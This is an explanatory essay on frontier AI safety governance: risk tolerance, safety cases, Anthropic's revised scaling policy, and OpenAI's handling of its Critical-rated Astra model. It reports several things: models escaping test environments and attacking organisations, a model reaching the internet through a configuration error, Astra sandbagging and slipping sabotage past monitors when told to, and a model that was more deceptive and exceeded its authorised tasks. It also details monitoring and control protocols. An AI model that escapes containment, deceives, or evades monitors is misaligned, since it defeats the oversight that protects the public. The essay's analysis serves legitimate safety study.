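Deciding how much risk is acceptable requires value judgments that better estimates would not settle, such as how to weigh a cure for one group of people against danger to another, and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to decide, and Campos and colleagues would have regulators do so through a democratic process. In US aviation, the regulator, not the manufacturer, sets the requirement that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours.

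There is a strong case for letting regulators decide how much mitigation is enough, because a developer receives much of the benefit from a risky release and bears little of the harm. Developers know more about their models and can use that knowledge to estimate the risk, but it doesn't qualify them to decide how much risk the public should bear. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would give that decision to federal agencies and national laboratories. Within six months, they would publish a common scale of AI hazards with required safeguards for each level, modeled on nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels. The scale would put companies under the same rules, but the agencies and laboratories would still need some idea of acceptable risk to decide which safeguards each level requires.

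Regulators in other industries agree little about how much risk is acceptable, which makes their limits hard to copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million per year to 1 in 100 billion. Most regulators appear to have borrowed their limits from each other, and few have systematically analyzed costs and benefits. Shipping regulators, for example, derived their limits from aviation, using companies' revenue as a measure of benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because a scientific discovery may be worth far more to society than the developer earns from it.

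Whoever sets the risk limit also has to say what it covers. A limit on harm within 12 months fits the business year but could miss harm from a weapon that takes three years to build. A limit for one type of attack has to be stricter than a limit for all types together. Geographic scope is also hard to set, because a model sold worldwide can cause harm anywhere and no national regulator answers to everyone at risk.

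In the meantime, each time a company releases a model, it accepts whatever risk its safeguards leave, and so sets a tolerance whether it means to or not. Campos and colleagues ask companies to write that level down, consult the public about it and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. Others could then challenge the published figure, but it wouldn't show how much risk the industry as a whole creates. If all twenty Seoul signatories kept to the hypothetical tolerance of 1 in 10,000 per year, and their risks were independent, the combined chance of a catastrophe would be about 1 in 500 per year, as high as that of the example model without safeguards. Only an authority over all the companies could limit the total risk and divide that limit among them.

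## Safety arguments and risk reports in place of fixed lists

A developer that cannot reliably quantify its residual risk can still explain why it thinks the risk is low enough. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to ask for this kind of explanation where a framework might otherwise fix a list of safeguards in advance. The argument has to be stronger for models that could do more harm. A page may be enough for a homework helper, but a developer needs a much longer argument and far better evidence for a model that could help to start a pandemic.

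### The parts of a safety case

A safety argument usually takes the form of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* explains that safety cases come from safety-critical industries and cover a system only in a given context. A safety case for a model that customers access through a filter therefore does not cover the same model after its developer publishes the weights.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends safety cases to development (including training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards), so a developer would need a safety argument before it has a product. The paper uses "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk. A safety case therefore still depends on a risk tolerance, and if nobody has stated one, readers have to guess what the developer was trying to prove.

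A safety case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is about a particular system and could turn out to be false. The evidence may be test results, security records or expert judgement. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by breaking the claim into smaller ones. A fixed list leaves out the argument. If testers found no way round a filter, for example, the result means little until the developer explains who the testers were, how long they tried and why real attackers would do no better.

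Most safety arguments about frontier models are of three kinds. A developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, which is easy to show for weak models but stops being true as models improve. It can argue that its safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model were capable of it. Or it can argue that the model lacks the propensity, meaning that it would not try to cause harm even if it could. This last claim is the hardest to establish, because the evidence comes mostly from observing the model's behaviour, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

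Suppose a company wants to sell access to a model that could guide a biology student through making a known pathogen. Its main claim is that six months of sales will not make small groups significantly more likely to carry out a mass-casualty biological attack. In this invented case, four smaller claims support it:

- The model cannot design new pathogens. Specialists using a version without safeguards failed at every design task.
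- Customers cannot reliably get help with known pathogens. Paid testers worked on the filters for 2,000 hours and extracted only fragments.
- Criminal groups cannot steal the weights. Hired hackers failed to reach them, and an auditor checked the access controls.
- No other route adds much risk. Outside biosecurity experts reviewed the company's list of routes and found no serious omission.

A critic can challenge specific claims in this case. If somebody publishes a working jailbreak after a month, the second claim fails, and so does the main claim until the company repairs and retests the filters. If the company's next model can design pathogens, the first claim no longer holds, and the filters and security must then stop skilled teams as well as students. The case includes no claim about the model's propensity to cause harm because the attacker is a person, and a model with no harmful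 aims of its own is still dangerous if it does what its users ask.

### Why Anthropic dropped its lists

Anthropic adopted this approach when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still current in December, says the company cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a future model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will then be needed. Anthropic prefers to state what a developer should have to argue and which attackers the argument should cover.

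Anthropic also changed how binding its commitments are, for a different reason. It described its 2025 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It now holds that a developer that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals. It therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

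These two changes do not depend on each other. A company could abandon fixed lists and still promise unconditionally not to proceed without a strong safety argument. Uncertainty about future safeguards justifies flexible wording, but only the concern about rivals could justify turning a promise into a recommendation.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that Anthropic had a further reason for the change. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could require very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. The new policy weakens that incentive because declaring a threshold crossed places less of a burden on the company, but the declaration also has less effect.

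### How the required argument grows

The policy sets out four thresholds in a table, with Anthropic's plans in one column and its recommendations for the industry in another. In shortened form:

| Threshold | What every developer should argue | What Anthropic plans on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Help for people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones |
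| Replacing scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons | The same, but for well-resourced teams, probably with security near RAND's fourth level | Apply protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | AI systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe | Describe abilities, propensities, monitoring and overall risk in its risk reports |
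| Automated research | No user, state-backed team or insider will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves | Monitor its AI development closely, pursue ambitious security research, test alignment and safeguards, and publish the findings |

For weapons, the safety argument has to cover more as the assumed attacker becomes more capable. At the higher threshold, a developer has to account for a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses that threshold if it lets such a team do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

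That definition dates from May 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) had covered significant help for threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, and damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new definition covers damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse, so a smaller disaster now counts, but the model must contribute to it in a more specific way. The new definition is also clearer to test, because testers can compare a team that has the model with a team that has the specialist.

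For misaligned AI, the kind of argument needed also changes with the risk. When sabotage is barely plausible, Anthropic accepts a fairly simple argument based on what the models cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably need to restrict the models' access to sensitive systems, review the code they write and monitor their behaviour. It will also need evidence that they have no tendency to deceive or sabotage. Evidence that the developer would detect sabotage is especially important, because sabotage usually has to go unnoticed to be irreversible.

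At the research threshold, a developer has to make all these arguments together and to a higher standard. Its internal controls should restrict even the chief executive and the technical staff with the most access. The developer also has to examine whether AI systems could have manipulated the evidence.

Anthropic makes weaker commitments as the danger grows. At the lower weapons threshold, and for misaligned AI, it expects to meet its own recommendations but doesn't guarantee it. At the higher weapons threshold, it states no such expectation. At the research threshold, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk. Williams and Freund point out that security at RAND's fourth level, which is meant to stop theft by states, is now only a recommendation. They also note that the new policy drops a requirement that, once a model could do the work of an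 entry-level researcher, Anthropic make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

The policy also doesn't specify what makes an argument "strong". Anthropic concedes that one company's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. Until third parties have that power, the company that wants to proceed also judges whether its own arguments are adequate.

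### What a risk report must contain

Anthropic makes its own arguments in its risk reports. For each threat, it must describe the evidence about the models' abilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and how well they work. It must then assess the remaining risk and state whether the models have crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it believes it meets the recommended standard. The report then gives an overall assessment and plans for further monitoring.

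The reports cover models that Anthropic uses only internally if they pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. This includes at least any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses such risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Williams and Freund consider this an advance, because a model can be dangerous before release and they knew of no other company that explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

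Anthropic also has to keep its practices in line with the safeguards it describes, or track and report noteworthy departures. Each report therefore still produces a list of safeguards, but the list covers current ones, whereas outsiders could use the old lists to learn what to expect of future models.

A report must also explain whether, and if so why, Anthropic believes that the benefits justify the risks. This is a looser test than the British rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. Suppose a model brings society $50 billion in benefits and $2 billion in expected harm. It would pass a simple comparison of benefits and harm even if the developer had declined a $10 million safeguard that would halve the harm, whereas the British rule would require that safeguard. Anthropic's policy also sets no method for valuing benefits, and Anthropic makes the estimate itself while earning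 money if it proceeds.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, approve each report and decide whether development and deployment go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report afterwards. They must approve it only if the decision relies heavily on an argument about the risks that competitors already pose.

In the August 2026 report, Anthropic made such an argument about misaligned models in high-stakes settings, using eight numbered claims that cover all three kinds of argument. It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that hidden and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other forms of misalignment. Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model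 were pervasively misaligned, so for that risk its case relies mainly on the model not being misaligned.

Anthropic supported its judgement of "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, a review of how it had trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. Each alone supported only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining weaker evidence is legitimate if the sources of error are separate. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is secretly misaligned, and that such a model would pass a certain test 30 per cent of the time, while a harmless one always passes. After one pass, the chance of misalignment falls to about 7 per cent. After a pass on a second, independent test that is equally good, it falls to about 2 per cent. But if a misaligned model that passes the first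 test always passes the second, the chance stays at 7 per cent. Readers therefore need to know how far the same errors could affect all four lines of evidence.

### Goals that are not hard commitments

Anthropic no longer promises particular future safeguards, so it publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It calls the goals "ambitious, yet achievable" and says they are not hard commitments. It promises to grade its progress in public and to try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot reach it. Anthropic wants the roadmap to put pressure on its staff to finish safety work that might otherwise lose out to commercial projects.

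In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme. It had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Better internal red-teaming is also one of its plans for the research threshold. Anthropic said in November that it had met that threshold, about a month after it reached the red-teaming goal.

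The goal was good because it had a date and a measurable standard, but Anthropic both chose the standard and judged whether it had met it. Other goals are harder to assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a newer one, a policy framework on how fast AI development should proceed. Anyone will be able to check whether Anthropic publishes the framework on time, but that will not show whether it could slow development.

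### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the same idea earlier, during training. The company proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

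A safety argument matters during training because the model can already run code and may find a way out of its test environment, and filters on customers' requests offer no protection at that stage. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, lists the three technical areas that the documentation should cover. The first is the training itself, where staff check the data and repair tasks that a model could cheat on. The second is containment, which includes hardened test environments and tamper-proof records of what the models do. The third is monitoring that catches known kinds of misbehaviour and urgently alerts staff.

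The procedure is demanding for one described as aspirational. A colleague looks for flaws in the case, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If staff discover a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, they must activate a plan for pausing every affected run. After a serious incident, OpenAI is to investigate the cause and publish its findings.

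In September, OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice and expected to change them. They also depend on employees feeling free to object. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's oversight bodies, says that OpenAI had dismissed all three the week before and that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the safety cases programme. The letter gives one side of a dispute, but if employees are afraid to speak, a dissent report may become a formality.

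### Flexibility against a visible line

To check a company against a fixed list, an outsider only needs to establish whether it had the listed safeguards when it crossed the threshold. A safety argument is harder to check because the outsider has to judge whether the reasoning is sound, often without seeing the redacted evidence. A company can therefore fail gradually by accepting slightly weaker reasons each time, without making any single decision that looks like a breach.

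The promise to pause was the most visible line in Anthropic's old policy. Williams and Freund worry that removing it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, since breaking the promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding comparable transparency. Anthropic has since said that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where no specific commitment applies, but outsiders cannot check whether it has done so.

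Williams and Freund answer their own objection by arguing that the line was never as firm as it looked. The old policy already allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if competitors went ahead without similar ones, and it never clearly defined the standards above ASL-3. They also doubted that the company would have paused. They conclude that openly dropping the promise is better than keeping one the company would not honour, and they value the risk reports and the roadmap as partial compensation.

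The same disagreement came up again in October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts an exchange between the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin objected that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not show that the risk was under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

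Flexibility is a good reason not to choose a filter's design three years ahead, but a much weaker reason to leave open what happens when a safety argument fails, because a company can decide that in advance without knowing anything about future technology. OpenAI's automatic pause shows that a safety case can include a fixed trigger. Williams and Freund suggest other commitments that Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of ability. Outsiders could check whether Anthropic kept either commitment without judging a safety case.

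### Unreasonable confidence

A more basic objection is that the companies do not understand the risks well enough to make these arguments. Collman, Rogero and Brewer raise it in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, their April 2025 review of five company frameworks. The review appeared in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation known for its pessimism about advanced AI, though the three spoke only for themselves. They think frontier research is very likely to cause an extinction-level disaster, but say that readers need not agree to see the faults they describe.

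Collman and colleagues mainly object that companies list the dangers they can foresee, guard against those, and treat the rest as negligible. Anthropic's policy at the time called for a compelling case that no threat outside its evaluations posed substantial risk, yet it left out highly persuasive AI because the company did not understand that danger well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that poor understanding of a danger is no evidence that the danger is small. The companies also treated test results as the limit of a model's ability, although a test can show only that a model is at least that capable.

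Some critics ask companies to publish how reliable their safeguards are, how often their tests are likely to miss warning signs, how much residual risk they would accept, and an estimate of total risk that includes unknown dangers. Companies have avoided this, and the critics suspect it is because honest figures would alarm investors and politicians.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy partly addresses this. The company must now assess overall and residual risk, and in August it listed several ways its case might be wrong, including that dangerous abilities or tendencies could appear suddenly as models grow. One of its eight claims was that its list of threats was sufficient, which at least gives critics a specific claim to dispute. But the company still described the risk as "low", which one reader may take to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000.

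The usual defence of such words is that figures would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. Collman and colleagues answer that a very wide range would honestly convey poor understanding, and that critics could then argue with it. They are right, but an estimate for dangers nobody has thought of would reflect its author's general outlook more than any evidence. They also want a developer to stop when the risk is high, or to state explicitly why it is worth continuing. Anthropic now has to state whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, but its policy does not specify what it must do if it concludes that they do not.

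## What OpenAI did when its Astra model reached the Critical level

OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply that rule for the first time, to Astra, an upcoming model that had become very good at hacking.

Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. These safeguards must work against malicious people inside and outside the company, and against a misaligned model. But OpenAI had not yet written the standard for them, so its staff were instructed to stop without a rule for when they could resume.

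### The Hugging Face incident and the warnings before it

OpenAI was already dealing with a separate failure. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and attacked several organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

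Months earlier, two employees had emailed senior executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly to release the models on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. The employees said that the company added no safeguards. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that, in the last weeks before the incident, OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

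OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded to the Times report by saying that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*). In its framework, OpenAI promises to track and appropriately investigate reports that it has violated the policy. If the Times account is right, the executives treated a safety concern as a scheduling problem, though it is unclear whether the emails counted as such reports.

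The framework also had a gap in its coverage of testing. At the High level, it requires safeguards against misalignment only before large-scale internal use, and a test may not count as such use. Testers use versions of a model that almost never refuse, so only the environment and the monitors protect outsiders during a test. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

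The California Attorney General's November *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

### 7 August: a level OpenAI could not rule out

After a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and it told the public the next day. OpenAI's framework does not include this among the conclusions its Safety Advisory Group can reach. The closest provision requires extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" the Critical level.

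OpenAI therefore acted while still uncertain, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4, and did more than its framework required. It also disclosed more than it had to, since the framework commits OpenAI to public disclosure only for major deployments and Astra was still unreleased.

It is less clear who did the assessment. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

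To tighten security around Astra, OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption of its weights. Automated monitors began to read the model's reasoning whenever it worked as an agent, including in training and tests, and could call in security staff to interrupt it. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

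That was less than the "halt" the framework calls for when a model is Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, and described this, rather than a halt, as the framework's requirement.

OpenAI has two possible defences. The first, which is reasonable, is that the halt may not have applied because OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was Critical. The second is that OpenAI specified the safeguards when it published its new measures, which would have ended the halt on the day it began. This defence is weak because nobody could check a project against headings such as "additional monitoring and detection capabilities", although the company's internal requirements may have been more exact.

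### 18 August: the pauses and their causes

Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

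OpenAI has explained the two-week pause in different ways. On 18 August, it cited both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, and told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On 1 September, it said it had paused after the incident to harden its training systems. It gave no dates for the pause in either post, so outsiders cannot tell whether the pause began before anyone suspected that Astra was Critical, in which case the framework's highest threshold did not prompt it.

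The causes of the other measures are easier to separate.

| Measure | Main cause | Compared with the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate stop to research runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | Hugging Face incident | Went beyond it, since the framework requires a halt only at Critical |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Incident, perhaps also Astra | Covered more models than the rule, but not all work on Astra |
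| Largest planned run on hold | Both | A halt, but for one run |
| Monitoring of reinforcement learning and tests with tools, for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above | Mostly the incident | Went beyond the explicit rules for a High model |
| Monitoring of every use of Astra with tools | Astra's assessment | Met the duty to protect a Critical model during development, with details OpenAI had to improvise |
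| Strictest isolation for Astra and for cyber-related work | Astra's assessment | As above |

OpenAI had rated its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, High for cybersecurity. The incident therefore led OpenAI to raise protection for a whole class of models, and Astra's assessment led it to add a further layer for Astra. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and tests already met the strictest requirements and went ahead, while a "significant number" of other jobs stayed paused. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

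OpenAI monitors the model in stages. Small classifiers inspect its internal activity at every token, the unit of text it produces, and pass anything worrying to automated investigators that are slower and use more computing power. These examine the model's actions, its reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour could therefore pass before anyone stops the model, which is a long time for software that can attack other computers by itself.

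OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors, not to the company's total computing. A job that needs 1,000 chips to run a model would therefore need roughly another 200 for monitoring. That is a substantial amount of computing power for a safeguard customers never see, and it shows that the new measures were more than a change of wording. The extra computing is needed mainly for risky work, and rises and falls with the amount of it.

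### 1 September: Critical confirmed

By 1 September, OpenAI was convinced that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, staff built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than Sol and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke through the protections of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

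The examples OpenAI published involve fewer than the "many" hardened systems in its definition of Critical, though it may have had others. It was right not to wait for a complete set, because waiting until the model had broken into dozens of systems would have meant spending weeks developing a Critical model with weaker protection.

The halt is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's account, in which work on Astra never stopped altogether. OpenAI restarted its large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating. It said it had put new safety and security requirements in place first, so it may have met the condition for ending a halt. But the public learned about the restart, the rating and the safeguards all at once.

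In one of the stronger test results, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. At Astra's rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would still have about an 83 per cent chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once. Separate classifiers and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts have to stop most of the requests that the model doesn't refuse, and OpenAI gave no figure in its September posts for how well all these safeguards work together.

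OpenAI also tested for misbehaviour like that in the July incident. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and left bait in the surrounding security systems, to see whether the models would attack those systems instead of doing the task. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on the number of tests. Zero attempts in 100 tests, for example, would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. The result would also be weaker evidence if Astra recognised the bait.

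### Release on 3 September

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days after confirming that it was Critical, and 27 days after first saying that it might be. By then, OpenAI also required a model to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks.

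OpenAI also reported that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. It has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers asked it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected and sometimes got acts of sabotage past the monitors. OpenAI pointed out that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that Astra breaks security rules less often than Sol.

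The framework requires the argument for safeguards to hold even if a High or Critical model is found to be able to undermine them. OpenAI essentially argues that Astra is aligned well enough not to use this ability. That may be true, but OpenAI had presented monitoring as a second layer in case alignment fails, and a misaligned model would have a reason to evade the monitors, so both layers could fail together. This is the weakest part of the case for release, and outsiders can see that only because OpenAI published the results.

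OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work. Everyone else got a more cautious model, with checks that might slow, pause or stop legitimate work. Even long-running tasks unrelated to security could trigger these checks. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, the user may be able to review the flagged action and continue. If another company's software is running the task through OpenAI's interface, the task stops.

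According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses. The limits therefore also reduce safety, because attackers with other tools can still exploit flaws that defenders don't find. Astra found two unknown flaws in a single evaluation, which gives some idea of what security teams were missing while they waited for access. OpenAI said it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. Starting with overly strict limits is sensible for a company's first model of this kind, provided the company later loosens them.

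### How well the safeguards matched the risk

Astra's case shows that a voluntary threshold can affect a company's decisions even when this disadvantages the company. It also shows one company applying stronger safeguards where it assessed the risk as higher. In research, OpenAI monitored models of Sol's strength during reinforcement learning and tests with tools, and monitored Astra whenever it used tools. It gave suspicious accounts a stricter version of the model, ordinary accounts the standard version, and selected security testers access to the strongest abilities. A uniform ban on cyber questions would have been easier to design but would have hindered defenders more.

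The case does not show whether OpenAI applied the right amount of protection, because the company declared its safeguards sufficient without stating how much risk it would tolerate or how much it estimated was left. It is also unclear how much of OpenAI's response was due to the threshold, because the Hugging Face incident had already made lax security embarrassing and expensive. A company that reached Critical without such an incident might do less.

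This one release is also no evidence of how a company behaves when its safeguards fall short, because OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough within four weeks. OpenAI faced a harder decision later in September.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had not met company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

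OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for what models can do, not for how they tend to behave. It includes alignment only as one argument a developer can use to show that its safeguards are sufficient. Yet a model that is no better at hacking than its predecessor poses more risk if it is more likely to exceed its instructions. OpenAI responded to that kind of risk when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra and gave up a planned launch. This is better evidence of restraint than the Astra release, which OpenAI delayed by only weeks.

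OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Its monitors had caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The isolation had failed again about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run under the new security requirements, but this time OpenAI's monitoring caught it. In July, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later, according to the company's account as the California Attorney General relates it.

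### The November account and the missing revision

On 18 November, OpenAI brought its new practices together in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes's summary, the company now divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, models train without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's own models look for ways out. Before employees use a model more widely, staff test whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, they run further tests and study the alerts from internal use.

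One important improvement on August's rules is that the system now automatically pauses the work and alerts security staff if a frontier research model reaches the internet, without waiting for them to decide. A new tool called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, not counting the time it takes to notice a problem. Output from frontier research models also stops if the tool goes down. OpenAI does not claim that its isolated environments are impossible to breach, and it accepts that demanding stronger evidence slows its releases. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* had announced that four outside groups would assess the company's safeguards from the inside.

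OpenAI promised in August to revise its Preparedness Framework. In late September, it was still working on a framework to codify its safety practices for training. On 10 November, the newest items on its safety news page, OpenAI's *Safety*, did not include a revised Preparedness Framework, and none seems to have appeared by early December. The November account is useful, but it describes current practice. A revised framework would commit the company in advance to requirements for a Critical model and conditions for ending a halt.

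The revision has become more urgent since August because Astra is no longer the only model rated Critical. By mid-November, OpenAI had rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity. It had also rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement. If a later model becomes Critical for self-improvement, the halt will apply again, and that model may need safeguards other than controls against hacking.

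## Promises that depend on what competitors do

OpenAI stopped parts of its work on its own in August and September 2026, for a few weeks at most. A company that stopped for a year would lose far more, because customers and researchers might leave for its rivals. The world might be hardly any safer, since anyone who wanted to misuse the company's models could use a competitor's instead. Several companies have therefore made some of their safeguards depend on what their rivals do.

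Their reasoning relies on marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds to the risk that other developers' models already pose. If three chatbots already explain how to grow a pathogen, a fourth adds little danger, even though it is as dangerous as each of the others. A model's marginal risk can therefore be much smaller than its residual risk, which Anthropic also calls its absolute risk.

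### How small marginal risks add up

Suppose five developers sell similar models, and each model has a 1 per cent chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 per cent.

If one developer withdrew its model and everyone who would have misused it gave up, the total risk would fall from 4.9 to 3.9 per cent. But most of them would switch to one of the other four models, so the total would fall only to 4.7 per cent. Under a rule that lets a developer continue as long as its marginal risk is below 0.5 per cent, all five developers would pass and the total would stay at 4.9 per cent. If the limit applied instead to each model's own risk, all five would fail. Halving each model's risk to meet the limit would reduce the total to about 2.5 per cent.

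The five marginal risks add up to 1 point, so under the test no developer is responsible for the other 3.9. A developer's result also depends on who else is in the market. If four developers had already withdrawn, each removing 0.2 points, the last would account for the remaining 4.1 and fail badly.

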